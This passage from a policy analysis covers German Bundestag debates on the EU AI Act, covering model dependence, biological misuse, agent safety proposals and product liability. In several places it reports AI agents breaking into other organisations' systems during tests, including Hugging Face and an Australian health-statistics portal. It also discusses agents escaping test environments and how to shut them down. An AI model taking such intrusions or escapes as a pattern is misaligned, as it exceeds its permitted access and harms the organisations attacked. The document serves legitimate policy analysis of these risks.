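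The SPD argued that the implementing bill fulfilled the motion's main aims and that developments in Europe had made the motion obsolete. The bill did set up the supervision that the Left wanted to strengthen. But a German law cannot tighten the AI Act, and on the same day the Greens were still calling for a compulsory public register of the state's AI applications. The Greens thought the motion focused very heavily on risks, but they considered the dangers real and supported it. In their recorded objections, none of the groups disputed that biased software can do widespread harm.

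### The Greens on AI agents

The Greens had submitted their own motion on the AI Act on 21 October 2025, as printed paper 21/2349. The motion, *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (Lenhard, von Notz and colleagues, 2025), contains 17 demands, most of them about German supervision. The Greens wanted more staff for the Federal Network Agency, an independent advisory council and a ban on biometric identification in public spaces, whether live or from recordings.

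In one passage closer to frontier AI, the Greens warned of "new risks" (*neue Risiken*) from AI agents for consumers, data protection, IT security and neutral competition. They doubted that the European laws on these subjects fitted together, and asked the government to start a European debate on agents and examine their effects in Germany.

This was far-sighted, coming nine months before the attack on Hugging Face. But apart from IT security, the list mostly describes agents that serve the wrong interests, such as a shopping agent that steers customers towards its maker's own products, which even a mediocre agent can do. The list omits the risk that a developer loses control of its agents, the case to which the systemic-risk rules most clearly apply.

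Lenhard and colleagues also wanted the government to report to the Bundestag every year on its implementation of the AI Act, new technical developments and any need for further rules. Under the coalition's resolution, the digital committee is to consult outside experts. They may well be franker than a ministry, but they cannot say what the government knows or intends.

*Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (2026), Bundestag printed paper 21/6404, records that seven committees recommended rejecting this motion on 10 June. The CDU/CSU, the SPD and the AfD voted against the Greens in each committee. The Left abstained because the Greens' newer resolution already contained most of the demands. The CDU/CSU and the SPD repeated word for word the reasons they had given against the Left's motion. The SPD's reason was more convincing here because the Greens' first demand was for an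 implementing bill, which the government presented in March 2026, although the Greens had wanted it in 2025.

The AfD called the Greens' motion a minor *Etikettenschwindel* (false labelling) and said it was intended to create more advisory boards from civil society. In its own 2025 questions, the AfD had wanted civil society and independent ethics councils to help monitor autonomous AI. Robin Jünger was the first to sign those questions and was the AfD's rapporteur on the motion.

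### Dependence on American models

According to *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* (Lenhard, Detzer and colleagues 2026), the US administration placed Anthropic's newest models under export controls in June 2026, and foreign users lost access. In their motion of 2 July (printed paper 21/6825), the Greens called this a wake-up call (*Weckruf*) and described "critical dependencies" (*kritische Abhängigkeiten*) on foreign models, cloud services and computing power.

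This kind of dependence fits two conditions of Article 3(65) well. If hundreds of European products run on one American model, a US government order can stop them all on the same day, which would have a significant impact on the Union market. The damage would also spread along the value chain, from the developer to the companies that build on its model and then to their customers.

The remaining condition, that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, is the difficult one. A company might argue that it depends on a frontier model because no weaker one can do the work. On the broader reading of "specific to", this could be enough. But a company that has built its product around an old, modest model will also be in trouble if the supplier withdraws it, as will one that loses its cloud storage or natural gas. The danger comes from having no substitute, and advanced capabilities are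 only one possible reason for that.

The duties in Article 55 suit this problem even less. A provider can test its model for dangerous abilities and add safeguards, but neither prevents its own government from banning exports. If the Commission took the model off the European market, it would cut off the same customers as an export ban would. Dependence is therefore better understood as systemic risk in the financial sense, like that of the ten banks holding the same securities.

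Lenhard and colleagues propose that the government record the digital dependencies of public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, particularly in AI, and set binding timetables for reducing the critical ones. A financial supervisor would probably also begin by surveying who is exposed. The survey would fill part of the gap in the new register of high-risk systems, which private operators do not have to join.

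Such a survey has to cover the AI models that suppliers use as well as the suppliers themselves. Suppose 12 hospital operators buy software from four German firms, with three customers each. No firm supplies more than a quarter of the operators, but if three of the firms rent the same American model, losing access to it would affect nine of the 12 operators. The government would have to ask each firm which model it uses and how quickly it could switch to another.

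The motion also calls for at least 100 billion euros in European funding for AI and the digital technologies it needs, public contracts for European and open-source products, and support for small models specialised in industrial tasks. Specialised models would reduce the dependence where they are good enough, but they could not replace a frontier model in a hospital or security agency that needs its abilities. Open-source models offer better protection against an export ban because a company that has downloaded the weights can keep using them, but this also makes a dangerous model hard to recall.

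### The report on AI and biological weapons

*Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundestag printed paper 21/7148, June 2026) is a research report rather than a motion. The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), run by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, wrote it after a request that began in the defence committee. The report deals with "misuse risks" (*Missbrauchsrisiken*) and security risks. It uses the term "systemic risk" in its account of the AI Act but not in the summary of its findings and policy options.

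TAB reviewed the research available up to May 2026 and commissioned two expert reports, one on existing rules and one on the knowledge and equipment needed for biological weapons. It gave particular weight to controlled studies, such as *uplift studies*, in which researchers compare people who can use an AI model with people who have only ordinary internet tools to measure how much the model helps. TAB used only public information and warns that few of the studies have been peer-reviewed. In many cases, researchers also keep the tasks and data secret for security reasons, so outsiders cannot check the studies.

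### What AI adds

Several language models match or clearly outperform human experts on tests of biological knowledge. It is less certain that this helps anyone produce a weapon. Several larger studies found no statistically significant improvement among beginners or experts. In a more recent study, students with little or no background in biology did much better when they used several models together, and sometimes reached expert level. But they were answering questions and solving set tasks, not working in a laboratory.

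TAB also describes a first larger study in real laboratories, in which people without significant laboratory experience completed some basic procedures no more successfully with language models than with ordinary internet tools. This is the best evidence against an alarming view of the technology, but laboratory trials take months, so the models tested are usually out of date by the time the results appear. The study also did not settle how much a model would help people who already have some training. TAB recommends further studies of this kind, perhaps at regular intervals.

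Researchers have used specialised biological models to redesign known proteins so that standard checks on DNA orders might not recognise the sequences. In experiments, however, many proteins redesigned with open-source models no longer seem to work, especially the larger ones. TAB doubts that AI can predictably improve complex properties of a virus, such as how easily it spreads, and considers designing entirely new pathogens not yet possible. Automated laboratories could eventually reduce the need for practical skill, but for now mainly states could develop autonomous laboratories for dangerous agents.

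The Bundestag report concludes that people with little or no training are still relatively unlikely to be able to produce a virus capable of causing a pandemic, but it recommends precautions because the consequences would be extreme. This is the right way to treat a small probability of a very large harm, although the evidence does not show how small the probability is.

Help with weapons seems to fit the AI Act most naturally of the examples in Recital 110, but it is unclear from the studies whether the newest models give dangerous practical help that older ones could not. This uncertainty is a good reason for the compulsory evaluations in the Code of Practice.

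### Does the Act cover biological models?

TAB considers it unclear how far the AI Act applies to models that specialise in biology. It cites an analysis from early 2025 by Moulange and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research institute. They thought it likely that the most advanced protein models, such as ESM3, count as general-purpose because they can perform many design tasks and other developers can build on them. They also saw a realistic possibility that such models fall into the systemic-risk category.

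The Commission's later guidelines make this harder to argue. A protein model designs molecules rather than producing language, images or video, so it does not meet their rough test for a general-purpose model. ESM3's developer reported about 10²⁴ operations of training compute, a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold. It is also unclear how to compare a protein model's capabilities with those of the most advanced chatbots. A specialised model could therefore pose one of the dangers named in Recital 110 and still fall outside the rules written for that danger.

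The European Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, could narrow this gap. Under the proposal, the Commission would monitor the "biological systemic risk" of AI models in biological applications and propose countermeasures. According to TAB, the proposal does not limit this monitoring to general-purpose models, so it would apply the word "systemic" to a field of use, which the AI Act does not do.

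### The policy options

Many of TAB's options lie outside AI law. The most concrete is to support the Biotech Act's rules on synthetic DNA and RNA, which would require suppliers to check that buyers of dangerous sequences have a legitimate need for them. Germany could also require publicly funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. Screening works regardless of which AI model, if any, a criminal has used, but it may miss redesigned sequences, and some suppliers abroad will not take part.

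The report cites an estimate by Zakaria and colleagues (2026) that every euro spent on compulsory screening would save the EU about six euros in avoided losses. The estimate depends largely on a survey in which experts put the annual probability of a biological event as damaging as the Covid-19 pandemic at 1.5 per cent. If that probability stayed constant and the years were independent, the probability of at least one such event in a decade would be 1 − 0.985¹⁰, or about 14 per cent. The experts' figure is a guess, but screening could still pay for itself even if they overstated the probability several times over.

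TAB is more cautious about restricting access to powerful biological models or their training data, because restrictions could hinder medical research and vaccine development. It suggests a national advisory body to weigh the risks of access against the benefits. The body could follow an "if-then" strategy proposed by the US National Academies, in which new findings or predefined thresholds trigger a new assessment and, if necessary, stricter measures. The Code of Practice uses risk tiers similarly, but each company sets its own.

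The remaining options are to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no binding system of inspections, and to improve outbreak detection and rapid vaccine development. TAB also suggests working with AI companies to spot conversations in which users appear to be planning harm. This might prevent an attack but would mean monitoring what people write to chatbots, and the summary does not discuss the consequences for privacy.

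TAB could not examine the unpublished tasks and data behind many of the studies, and the national advisory body would have the same problem. The AI Office receives some of this evidence in model reports from the Code's signatories. Unless the AI Office or the companies shared it, German experts would have to decide whether a threshold had been crossed without seeing some of the most relevant test results.

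## The Bundestag debates of autumn 2026 and the Greens' motion

In autumn 2026, German politicians began to debate whether governments should slow the development of AI itself. Over the summer, AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and members of several Bundestag groups wanted stronger protection. They disagreed about who should provide it, and some also wanted Germany to catch up in AI.

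### A moratorium, a slowdown or international rules

Konstantin von Notz, deputy leader of the Green group, made the most far-reaching proposal. In a guest article for the news portal T-Online, he and his office manager Jörn Pohl wrote that time was running out and politicians could hardly avoid a moratorium on new AI applications. They did not want humanity's survival to depend on the goodwill and moods of a handful of "tech oligarchs". They also called for international minimum rules, a body to monitor compliance and closer supervision of AI laboratories, and thought only the United Nations could coordinate all this.

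A moratorium on *applications* would be badly targeted if governments took the word literally. It would stop a clinic from introducing a new program for reading X-rays, but a laboratory could keep training a stronger model as long as it did not turn the model into a product. It would also not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running in a test. Von Notz and Pohl probably had something wider in mind, since they also wanted to supervise the laboratories.

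Germany could not impose such a moratorium alone. The AI Act harmonises the rules for AI systems across the EU, and according to its first recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of these systems unless the Act expressly allows it. The EU could amend the Act, but this would take years at the pace of the original negotiations.

Karl Lauterbach (SPD), a former health minister who chairs the Bundestag's research committee, also thought that self-regulation by the companies was not enough. He warned that AI might soon be able to develop substances harmful to health or attack financial markets, as Deutschlandfunk (2026) reported on 16 September. An attack on financial markets is close to the oldest meaning of systemic risk. A harmful substance might injure a few people or a great many, and the AI Act's reference to chemical weapons concerns harm on the larger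 scale.

In the same report, digital minister Karsten Wildberger (CDU) called for international rules and said that governments had to recognise and contain the risks early. He added that developing AI in Germany could secure prosperity and competitiveness.

### The current-affairs debate of 25 September

The Greens requested a current-affairs debate on AI safety. Their parliamentary manager Irene Mihalic asked whether the state was doing enough to protect people and called on the government to provide an "AI protection plan" (*KI-Schutzplan*), according to dpa-AFX. By the time of the debate, the public had also learned that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government statistics portal connected with Australia's health system. Wildberger told the BBC he found this very worrying.

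Franziska Brantner, co-leader of the Green party, called for supervisors who could meet the companies as equals and wanted the new rules to also cover liability. She also stressed the opportunities of AI and said anyone who lacks the technology remains dependent on others, dpa-AFX reported.

Thomas Jarzombek, parliamentary state secretary in the digital ministry, spoke for the CDU side. In 2023, in opposition, he had put research and jobs before regulation. He still wanted the main effort to go into making it easier to found AI companies, but now also saw a need for global safety standards. He described the new German AI safety institute, which still had no director, as a team that would help and fend off attacks, not as a traditional authority.

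Lauterbach wanted developers of new models to slow down. He expected that within two years at the latest, AI would do most of the work of developing AI. But he also warned of "brutal dependence" if Germany did not catch up in building its own AI.

These two aims are easier to combine than they sound. Suppose a German developer has a sixty-fourth of the computing power of the leading laboratories. If everyone quadruples their computing power each year, the German developer stays at a sixty-fourth. If the leaders stop increasing theirs while it keeps quadrupling, it catches up after three years, since 4³ = 64. But it would then have a model as powerful as the ones that had worried Lauterbach, and would have to stop there too, because a slowdown that exempted whoever was behind would only postpone the danger.

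The remaining groups said less about how to control powerful models. Sonja Lemke of the Left insisted that companies pay the authors and artists whose works they use to train AI. Unpaid use harms identifiable people, and copyright law can address it however capable the model is. Tobias Ebenberger of the AfD said that nobody could want an artificial superintelligence that had made itself independent. Hardly anyone would disagree, but the harder question is what the state should do to prevent it.

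### The research committee and the AfD's questions on Mythos

The research committee scheduled an expert session on the safety of AI "in the age of AI agents" for 9 October (Bundestag, *Fachgespräch*, 2026). In such sessions, members question invited experts but do not vote.

The research committee was a sensible place for the subject, because the AI Act largely exempts research, including most of the AI projects that the federal government funds. The government could still require every publicly funded project to run its agents in a secure test environment. It would not need a German law or a change to the AI Act to do this, but the requirement would not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic in California.

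On 20 October the parliamentary news service reported a new minor interpellation from the AfD (printed paper 21/8325). According to the Bundestag's *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026), the AfD asked about Anthropic's model Mythos and its ability to quickly find weaknesses in existing software. Mythos was a better subject for a parliamentary question than the staged blackmail test the AfD had asked about in 2025, because finding flaws in software has immediate consequences for everyone who runs it.

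The government had been worried about Mythos for months. The National Security Council met in secret in the spring to discuss what would happen if the model spread, according to osna.fm's *German Government Warns Over US AI "Mythos" Potential to Skyrocket Cyberattack Risks*, which cites the newspaper Handelsblatt. But at the end of October the cybersecurity agency BSI had still not tested the model, so the government had to rely largely on Anthropic and foreign testers for information about its limits.

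### The Greens' motion and where it stands

By 29 October the Greens had put their own demands into a motion, which the Bundestag's *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI* (2026) announced that day. The motion's title, *KI-Sicherheit stärken – Risiken leistungsfähiger KI-Systeme wirksam begrenzen*, refers to the "risks of powerful AI systems", not to systemic risk. The Bundestag first debated the motion on 13 November as printed paper 21/8810 and referred it to the committees, with the digital committee in the lead.

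No committee recommendation on the new motion was known by early December. This is not unusual, since the Greens' motion of October 2025 waited nearly eight months for one. The CDU/CSU and the SPD voted against that earlier motion and will probably reject this one too, although the SPD's Lauterbach has called for a slowdown. His call goes further than any of the new demands listed in the Bundestag's official summary, *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026), which do not include von Notz's moratorium.

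The Greens also want suitable liability rules for providers and their executives. Germany can meet some of their other demands with its own money and staff, some require European law, and the rest depend on other governments.

### Money for the BSI and an independent testing body

The Greens ask for more staff, money and technical equipment for the BSI, and want the AI safety institute to become a capable and independent testing body. Germany can do both on its own through the federal budget, though it would also need a national law if the institute is to be legally independent. EU law does not limit how many experts a member state employs, as long as those experts leave enforcement of Article 55 to the AI Office.

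Support for this demand extends beyond the Greens. Bitkom, which opposes regulatory powers for the institute, wrote that the federal government lacked a sufficiently detailed picture of what frontier models can do. The disagreement is over whether the staff should help repel attacks, as Jarzombek's team would, or test models, as the Greens want. The same experts could do both jobs at first, but a team that needs a developer's help during an attack may be reluctant to publish a damaging test result about that company soon afterwards.

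More testers would help the government give warnings sooner, though they would not prevent harm directly. The benefit would therefore be greatest for systemic harm, where one finding can protect many organisations at once.

### Preparing critical infrastructure

The Greens want the federal government to work with the Länder to prepare authorities, companies and operators of critical infrastructure for new security risks caused by AI. They propose advice, recommendations, emergency plans and clear public information about cyber risks.

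A week before the press reported on the motion, many operators took their websites offline as a precaution because of a critical flaw in the programming language PHP. Rebecca Lenhard, who co-wrote the motion, said that attackers could use AI to find and exploit such flaws ever faster (dts, *Nach PHP-Sicherheitslücke*). This was a case of common exposure, since the operators all depended on the same software.

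An invented example shows why speed matters. Suppose that 10,000 organisations use a program with a newly published flaw, and that half of those still vulnerable install the repair every five days. If attackers need 30 days to exploit the flaw, about 156 organisations are still vulnerable by then, after six halvings. If AI cuts the attackers' time to three days, about 6,600 are still vulnerable. If advice from the BSI then leads half of the remaining organisations to install the repair every two and a half days, the number falls to about 4,350. Preparation prevents about a third of the exposures, but far more organisations are still vulnerable than the original 156, so operators also need plans for working through a successful attack.

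European law already covers much of this. Under the NIS-2 directive, companies in sectors such as energy, transport and health must manage their cyber risks and report significant incidents. Von Notz spoke in the Bundestag's first debate on the German implementing bill, which became law at the end of 2025. The directive does not require the state to give each waterworks practical help, but Germany can provide it without EU approval.

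This is probably the most useful demand in the motion, because it helps no matter who built the attacker's model. A hospital that can treat patients for three days without its network is better protected against an escaped agent, a criminal using a Chinese open-source model and an ordinary power failure. The AfD also has a motion on protecting IT systems and strengthening national crisis preparedness, and the Bundestag scheduled its first debate for 9 December, according to the Bundestag's *Besserer Schutz von informationstechnischen Systemen vor Angriffen* (2026).

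### Binding requirements for autonomous and self-improving systems

The Greens want binding safety requirements for autonomous AI applications and for those that further develop themselves or other AI systems. They also want independent tests. These demands address loss of control, which fits the AI Act's definition of systemic risk better than most of the dangers the Bundestag has discussed, because it depends on advanced capabilities and because a fault in one model can affect every agent built on it.

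Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already sets such requirements for models with systemic risk, and the Code of Practice commits its signatories to outside testing and to examining whether a model could improve other AI systems on its own. The main gap is that companies turning someone else's model into an agent have few duties under the Act unless the agent is classed as high-risk.

Germany cannot close this gap with a national law, for the same reason it cannot impose a moratorium. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, but only in areas the Act already names, such as employment or critical infrastructure. Creating a class for autonomous agents in general would require the European Parliament and the Council to amend the Act. The federal government can push for such an amendment in Brussels, and in the meantime it can set requirements in the contracts under which its own authorities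 buy agents.

The word "autonomous" will be hard to define in the amendment. The AI Act's definition of an AI system already includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy", so a rule for all of them would cover spam filters. "Self-improving" is no easier to define, because it could describe both a shop's recommendation program that learns from each purchase and a model that designs and trains its successor, which are very different systems. It would make more sense to ask whether an agent has permission to spend money, run code on other people's computers, copy itself or change the way a model is trained.

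If AI begins to do most of the work of developing AI, as Lauterbach expects, this will happen inside a few laboratories, months before anyone sells the result. A requirement for *applications* would not cover AI at that stage, and the Act's research exemption is an obstacle to a requirement for models. The Greens would have to ask for a change to that exemption to cover the case that worries them most.

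### How to switch off an agent

The Greens also want the government to examine how such systems can be interrupted in an emergency and safely shut down. This is more modest than demanding a compulsory off switch, and sensible, because it is not obvious how such a switch would work.

An agent is easiest to stop when it runs on its operator's own servers. The operator can withdraw the agent's passwords and access keys, cut its network connection and stop the computation. This works only if the operator notices in time and knows where every copy is running. If the agent has planted a program on somebody else's server, that program keeps running until the server's owner finds it. If people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can shut down all the copies centrally.

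Stopping an agent can also do harm. If an agent is halfway through changing the settings of a waterworks, someone has to bring the pumps into a safe state before shutting it down. If hospitals in several cities use agents built on the same model, an emergency shutdown by the model's developer would stop all those agents at once, much as an American export ban would. Each hospital therefore needs a way to work without its agent before the developer can safely shut the model down.

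Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. This will not apply until December 2027, and most office agents are not high-risk. Germany can research shutdowns now, for instance by having the BSI and the safety institute practise them with operators. A good shutdown procedure can keep harm from spreading from one organisation to hundreds, though it does not prevent the first intrusion.

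### Compulsory review of serious incidents

The Greens want a compulsory investigation of every serious incident, with the results made public. The reports that providers must already send to the AI Office do not meet this demand, because the public has no right to read them and they depend on what the provider knows and considers serious.

Germany could do part of this alone by starting with the victims. A German hospital covered by the NIS-2 rules must report a significant attack to the authorities whether the attacker was a person or an AI agent. The BSI could investigate such cases and publish its findings, roughly as Germany's air accident investigators do. They look for causes in order to prevent further accidents, and leave blame to the courts. But the BSI could question a developer in California only with the company's cooperation or the AI Office's powers.

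A published report that explains exactly how an agent got out of its test environment may help others do the same, so investigators would have to wait to publish until the affected companies had fixed the vulnerability. The demand is also in tension with the Greens' wish to make executives liable, because managers who fear a personal claim will tell investigators as little as they can. The air accident model addresses this by limiting how others may use witness statements, and the government could adopt a similar rule.

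Like testing, a review does not prevent harm in the case it examines. It is most valuable for incidents that did little damage, because every other copy of the system may have the same fault. The AI Act's definition is also most likely to miss these incidents.

### International oversight

The Greens want the government to work for common safety standards and independent supervision at the European and international level, for instance at the United Nations. EU law cannot meet this demand because the AI Act binds only companies that supply the European market. If other governments agreed, such oversight could reduce the danger that laboratories neglect safety for fear of being overtaken. Such a race raises the risk of every form of systemic harm, and no single company can end it by being careful.

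Wildberger and Jarzombek also called for international rules or standards, and this is where the government and the Greens agree most. Agreement requires little of either side at this stage. It is also the demand that Germany is least able to fulfil, because the General Assembly can only recommend standards, and the United States and China each have a veto in the Security Council. Germany can make more practical contributions, such as testing methods that other countries adopt or experts who could inspect a laboratory if a treaty ever allowed it.

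### Should German companies come first?

Many members of the Bundestag see dependence on foreign AI as the more urgent problem. Asked about the American order that cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, interior minister Alexander Dobrindt said that a country unable to help shape such innovations could "very quickly" find itself "among the victims" (Newswav's *Minister*). On this view, Germany should have capable models of its own before it focuses on regulating them, because without them it can neither test the best models nor prevent others from cutting off its access, and supervision takes money and experts away from other work.

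The AfD has developed this argument the most. In one of two motions for a debate in June, it asked the government to start a German-led European project, modelled on the aircraft maker Airbus, to develop language models, data infrastructure and computing capacity. It also wanted Germany to raise research and development spending to 4 per cent of economic output by 2028. In the other motion, it called for cheap energy for data centres, including a return to nuclear power, and for the EU to cut its bureaucracy by at least 80 per cent, according to the Bundestag's *Anträge zur Künstlichen Intelligenz werden beraten* (2026).

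The objection is right that supervision does not create an alternative supplier. If Washington blocks a model again, a larger BSI will not give German companies access to it. But a European model would still need supervision, because an agent that escapes from a test in Heidelberg is as dangerous as one that escapes in California, and closer to German networks. The AfD wanted the Airbus-style project to operate exclusively under European standards and law, which is hard to reconcile with cutting most of the EU's rules.

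The two aims compete less for money than the objection suggests. Even the generous annual budget Bitkom proposed for a safety institute is less than a thousandth of the European funding Lenhard and colleagues requested in July for AI and related technologies. The aims compete more for staff, since anyone who can test a frontier model could also earn a good salary building one.

### A pause that binds only Europeans

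A national or European pause would not bind American and Chinese developers, who make nearly all the most capable models. This is a serious objection to the moratorium. Suppose ten laboratories work at the frontier, one of them European, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of a grave loss of control in a given year. The probability of at least one such event is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18.3 per cent. If only the European laboratory stops, the probability falls to 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 16.6 per cent. Europe would give up its place at the frontier for a small reduction in risk, and even that could disappear if the other laboratories hired the European one's researchers.

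Supporters of a pause can point to the size of the European market, which is a good argument for product rules but a weak one for a pause in development. The EU can require any company to meet its conditions before selling a model there, and some companies would change their model everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions. But a company can train and test a model for a year without selling it in Europe.

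A better reply is that other countries may join in. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal supervisor exists (Fersen 2026, *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung*). Eight days earlier, Sanders had appeared at the same event as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, who also wants to curb AI companies. Sanders hopes for a treaty between Trump and China's president Xi Jinping. But Bannon wants to cut off technology exchange with China, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan aims to cement American dominance. An American pause was therefore possible but unlikely in late 2026.

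Germany could offer to join a pause that took effect only once the United States and China had accepted it. Von Notz and Pohl came close to proposing this when they asked for an international agreement under the United Nations. The objection does not apply to most of motion 21/8810, because operators in Germany benefit from better emergency plans even if no laboratory slows down, and arguably need them more in that case.

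### Warning or advertising?

Sceptics also object that talk of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, mainly advertises the companies that claim to be building it. Fersen, who disagrees, quotes a 2023 commentary on netzpolitik.org that called AI hype the best marketing technology companies could wish for. The objection has some merit. Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone in 2025, and a model that is supposedly too dangerous to release gets more attention than a merely useful one.

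Fersen answers that the companies sell superintelligence as a product but fight the warnings about it. If the warnings raised share prices, Fersen argues, the industry would encourage them. The investor Marc Andreessen called many of the people issuing warnings "paid to be doomers", and his firm and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman founded a campaign network with 100 million dollars to support AI-friendly politicians. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said in September that no new laws were needed. Fersen also points out that some of those who warn, such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have no obvious product to sell.

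This is a good answer to the claim that all warnings are advertising, but it treats the industry as having a single interest. Fersen himself mentions that Anthropic supported a Californian transparency law, and that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of spreading fear to obtain rules that suited it. A company with a large safety department might well gain from rules that burden its smaller rivals. Fersen also implies that the marketing theory is weaker because Andreessen holds it, when he writes that German sceptics speak the language of the "accelerationists". Andreessen's support is not evidence against the theory, and none of these arguments helps to establish whether superintelligence is near.

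The evidence about the summer's incidents is better than the evidence about Mythos's capabilities, because part of it comes from a victim. Hugging Face discovered the attack and reconstructed the agents' actions, and it had no reason to advertise OpenAI's models. Claims about what Mythos can do come largely from Anthropic, which sells it, so the sceptics have a stronger case there. Politicians who suspect Anthropic of exaggerating have a reason to want the BSI to test the model.

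Von Notz has argued on both sides of this question. In the T-Online article, he and Pohl wrote that humanity was standing on a cliff and looking into the abyss. In October, announcing an online discussion with Lenhard and the Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky, he wrote that policy should follow neither sales promises nor dramatic scenarios alone (Notz 2026, *Online-Fachgespräch „KI außer Kontrolle?“*). The second position is easier to defend, and it fits the motion better than it fits the moratorium. Stronger defences against cyberattacks are worth having even if superintelligence never arrives, while a halt to all new AI applications would be hard to justify unless the danger is nearly as great as he and Pohl described.

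## Liability as an instrument against systemic harm

Liability law makes whoever causes damage pay for it, and the Greens' motion of October 2026 calls for AI companies and their executives to be liable for serious incidents. Germany was then finishing a reform of part of this law, the new Product Liability Act, which covers software and AI and applies from 9 December 2026. The reform makes it easier for an injured person to sue a developer, but it deals with harm to individuals, so much of what the AI Act calls systemic risk falls outside it.

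### Damage, defect and causation

A claimant normally has to prove that they suffered a kind of damage the law compensates, that the defendant's product was defective or the defendant was careless, and that this caused the damage. This is much easier when a driverless car brakes too late and breaks a cyclist's leg than when the damage is a gradual loss of trust in the news. A defect is also harder to prove in a general-purpose model than in a brake. People know that such models make mistakes, so a single wrong answer does not prove that a model is less safe than users are entitled to expect.

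Claimants can fail to prove causation even when the total harm is beyond doubt. Suppose that 1,000 patients a year suffer a certain complication, and that a chatbot's bad advice raises the number to 1,400. The chatbot has harmed 400 people, but the probability that any one patient is among them is only 400 ÷ 1,400, or about 29 per cent. No patient can prove their case, so the developer pays nothing. If the number had risen to 2,500, the probability would be 60 per cent. A court that required patients to show only that the chatbot probably caused their complication might then make the developer compensate all 2,500, including the 1,000 who would have fallen ill anyway.

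### The new Product Liability Act

The Act implements an EU directive of October 2024. The press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported in early October that the Bundestag had passed it that week. The law appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), and differs from the government's bill only in the section on the disclosure of evidence. The 1989 Act continues to apply to products that were on the market by 8 December. A dispute about a model released in the summer of 2026 will therefore usually fall under the old law, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether software supplied online is a product under that law.

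Under the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not careless. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, except for open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the makers of both are liable. A model inside a hiring tool or a medical program would probably be such a component. Its developer is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. This resembles the division Sandra Wachter proposed in 2023 with her comparison of clay and vases.

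A company that substantially changes a product without the manufacturer's consent and puts it back on the market becomes a manufacturer itself. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that a company training an AI on its own data could be making such a change. If so, a company could become liable for a model after far less training than the one-third test in the Commission's guidelines requires.

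Several provisions suit AI well. A court must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release and the cybersecurity rules that apply to the product. A manufacturer remains responsible for missing security updates as long as it can still supply them. If a criminal exploits a defect, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount. When several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them. The old limit of 85 million euros on a manufacturer's total liability for personal injury disappears.

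### Access to the developer's evidence

Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product breaks a binding safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, but the patients in the example above would still fail because 29 per cent is too low to meet that standard.

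The Digital Omnibus weakens the presumption that a product is defective if it breaches safety rules, because claimants cannot rely on a breach of the duties for high-risk AI systems until those duties apply in December 2027. Article 55 of the AI Act already applies, but a court might not treat it as a product safety rule because it mostly regulates how providers assess their models, not what the models must be like.

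Experts disagreed about disclosure at a Bundestag hearing in April, according to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). Julian Kulaga of the chamber of commerce organisation DIHK criticised the lack of safeguards for trade secrets and warned of higher prices and harm to Germany as a business location. Felix Methmann of the consumer federation vzbv criticised the lack of disclosure by third parties and wanted a right to information before a lawsuit begins. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little practical need for that right, because the prospect of disclosure in court would already give companies a reason to show their evidence earlier. He also doubted that Germany was entitled to introduce disclosure by third parties.

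The Bundestag extended disclosure to third parties anyway. Courts can now order suppliers, software companies and market surveillance authorities to disclose evidence, although third parties may withhold trade secrets. As a safeguard, the law lets an independent expert examine sensitive material, such as source code or training data, before the other side sees it. A&O Shearman notes that the Bundestag did not adopt the explicit ban on fishing expeditions that the Bundesrat had wanted.

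Disclosure could matter more for frontier models than for most products. If a model injures someone through a risk that its developer had called acceptable in its model report, the report would be excellent evidence. Company lawyers would then have a reason to make the next report less candid, which would leave the AI Office worse informed.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on negligence. The September 2022 proposal would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty and that an AI system's output had caused the damage, the court could also have presumed that the breach had influenced the output. Each country would have decided which kinds of damage to compensate, and companies could also have relied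 on the directive.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. The Commission was also trying to reduce the burden of digital rules on business, and critics of the proposal thought the new product liability rules and the AI Act made it unnecessary. Axel Voss, the CDU politician who was the European Parliament's rapporteur for the proposal, objected that the Commission was choosing legal uncertainty that would benefit large technology companies.

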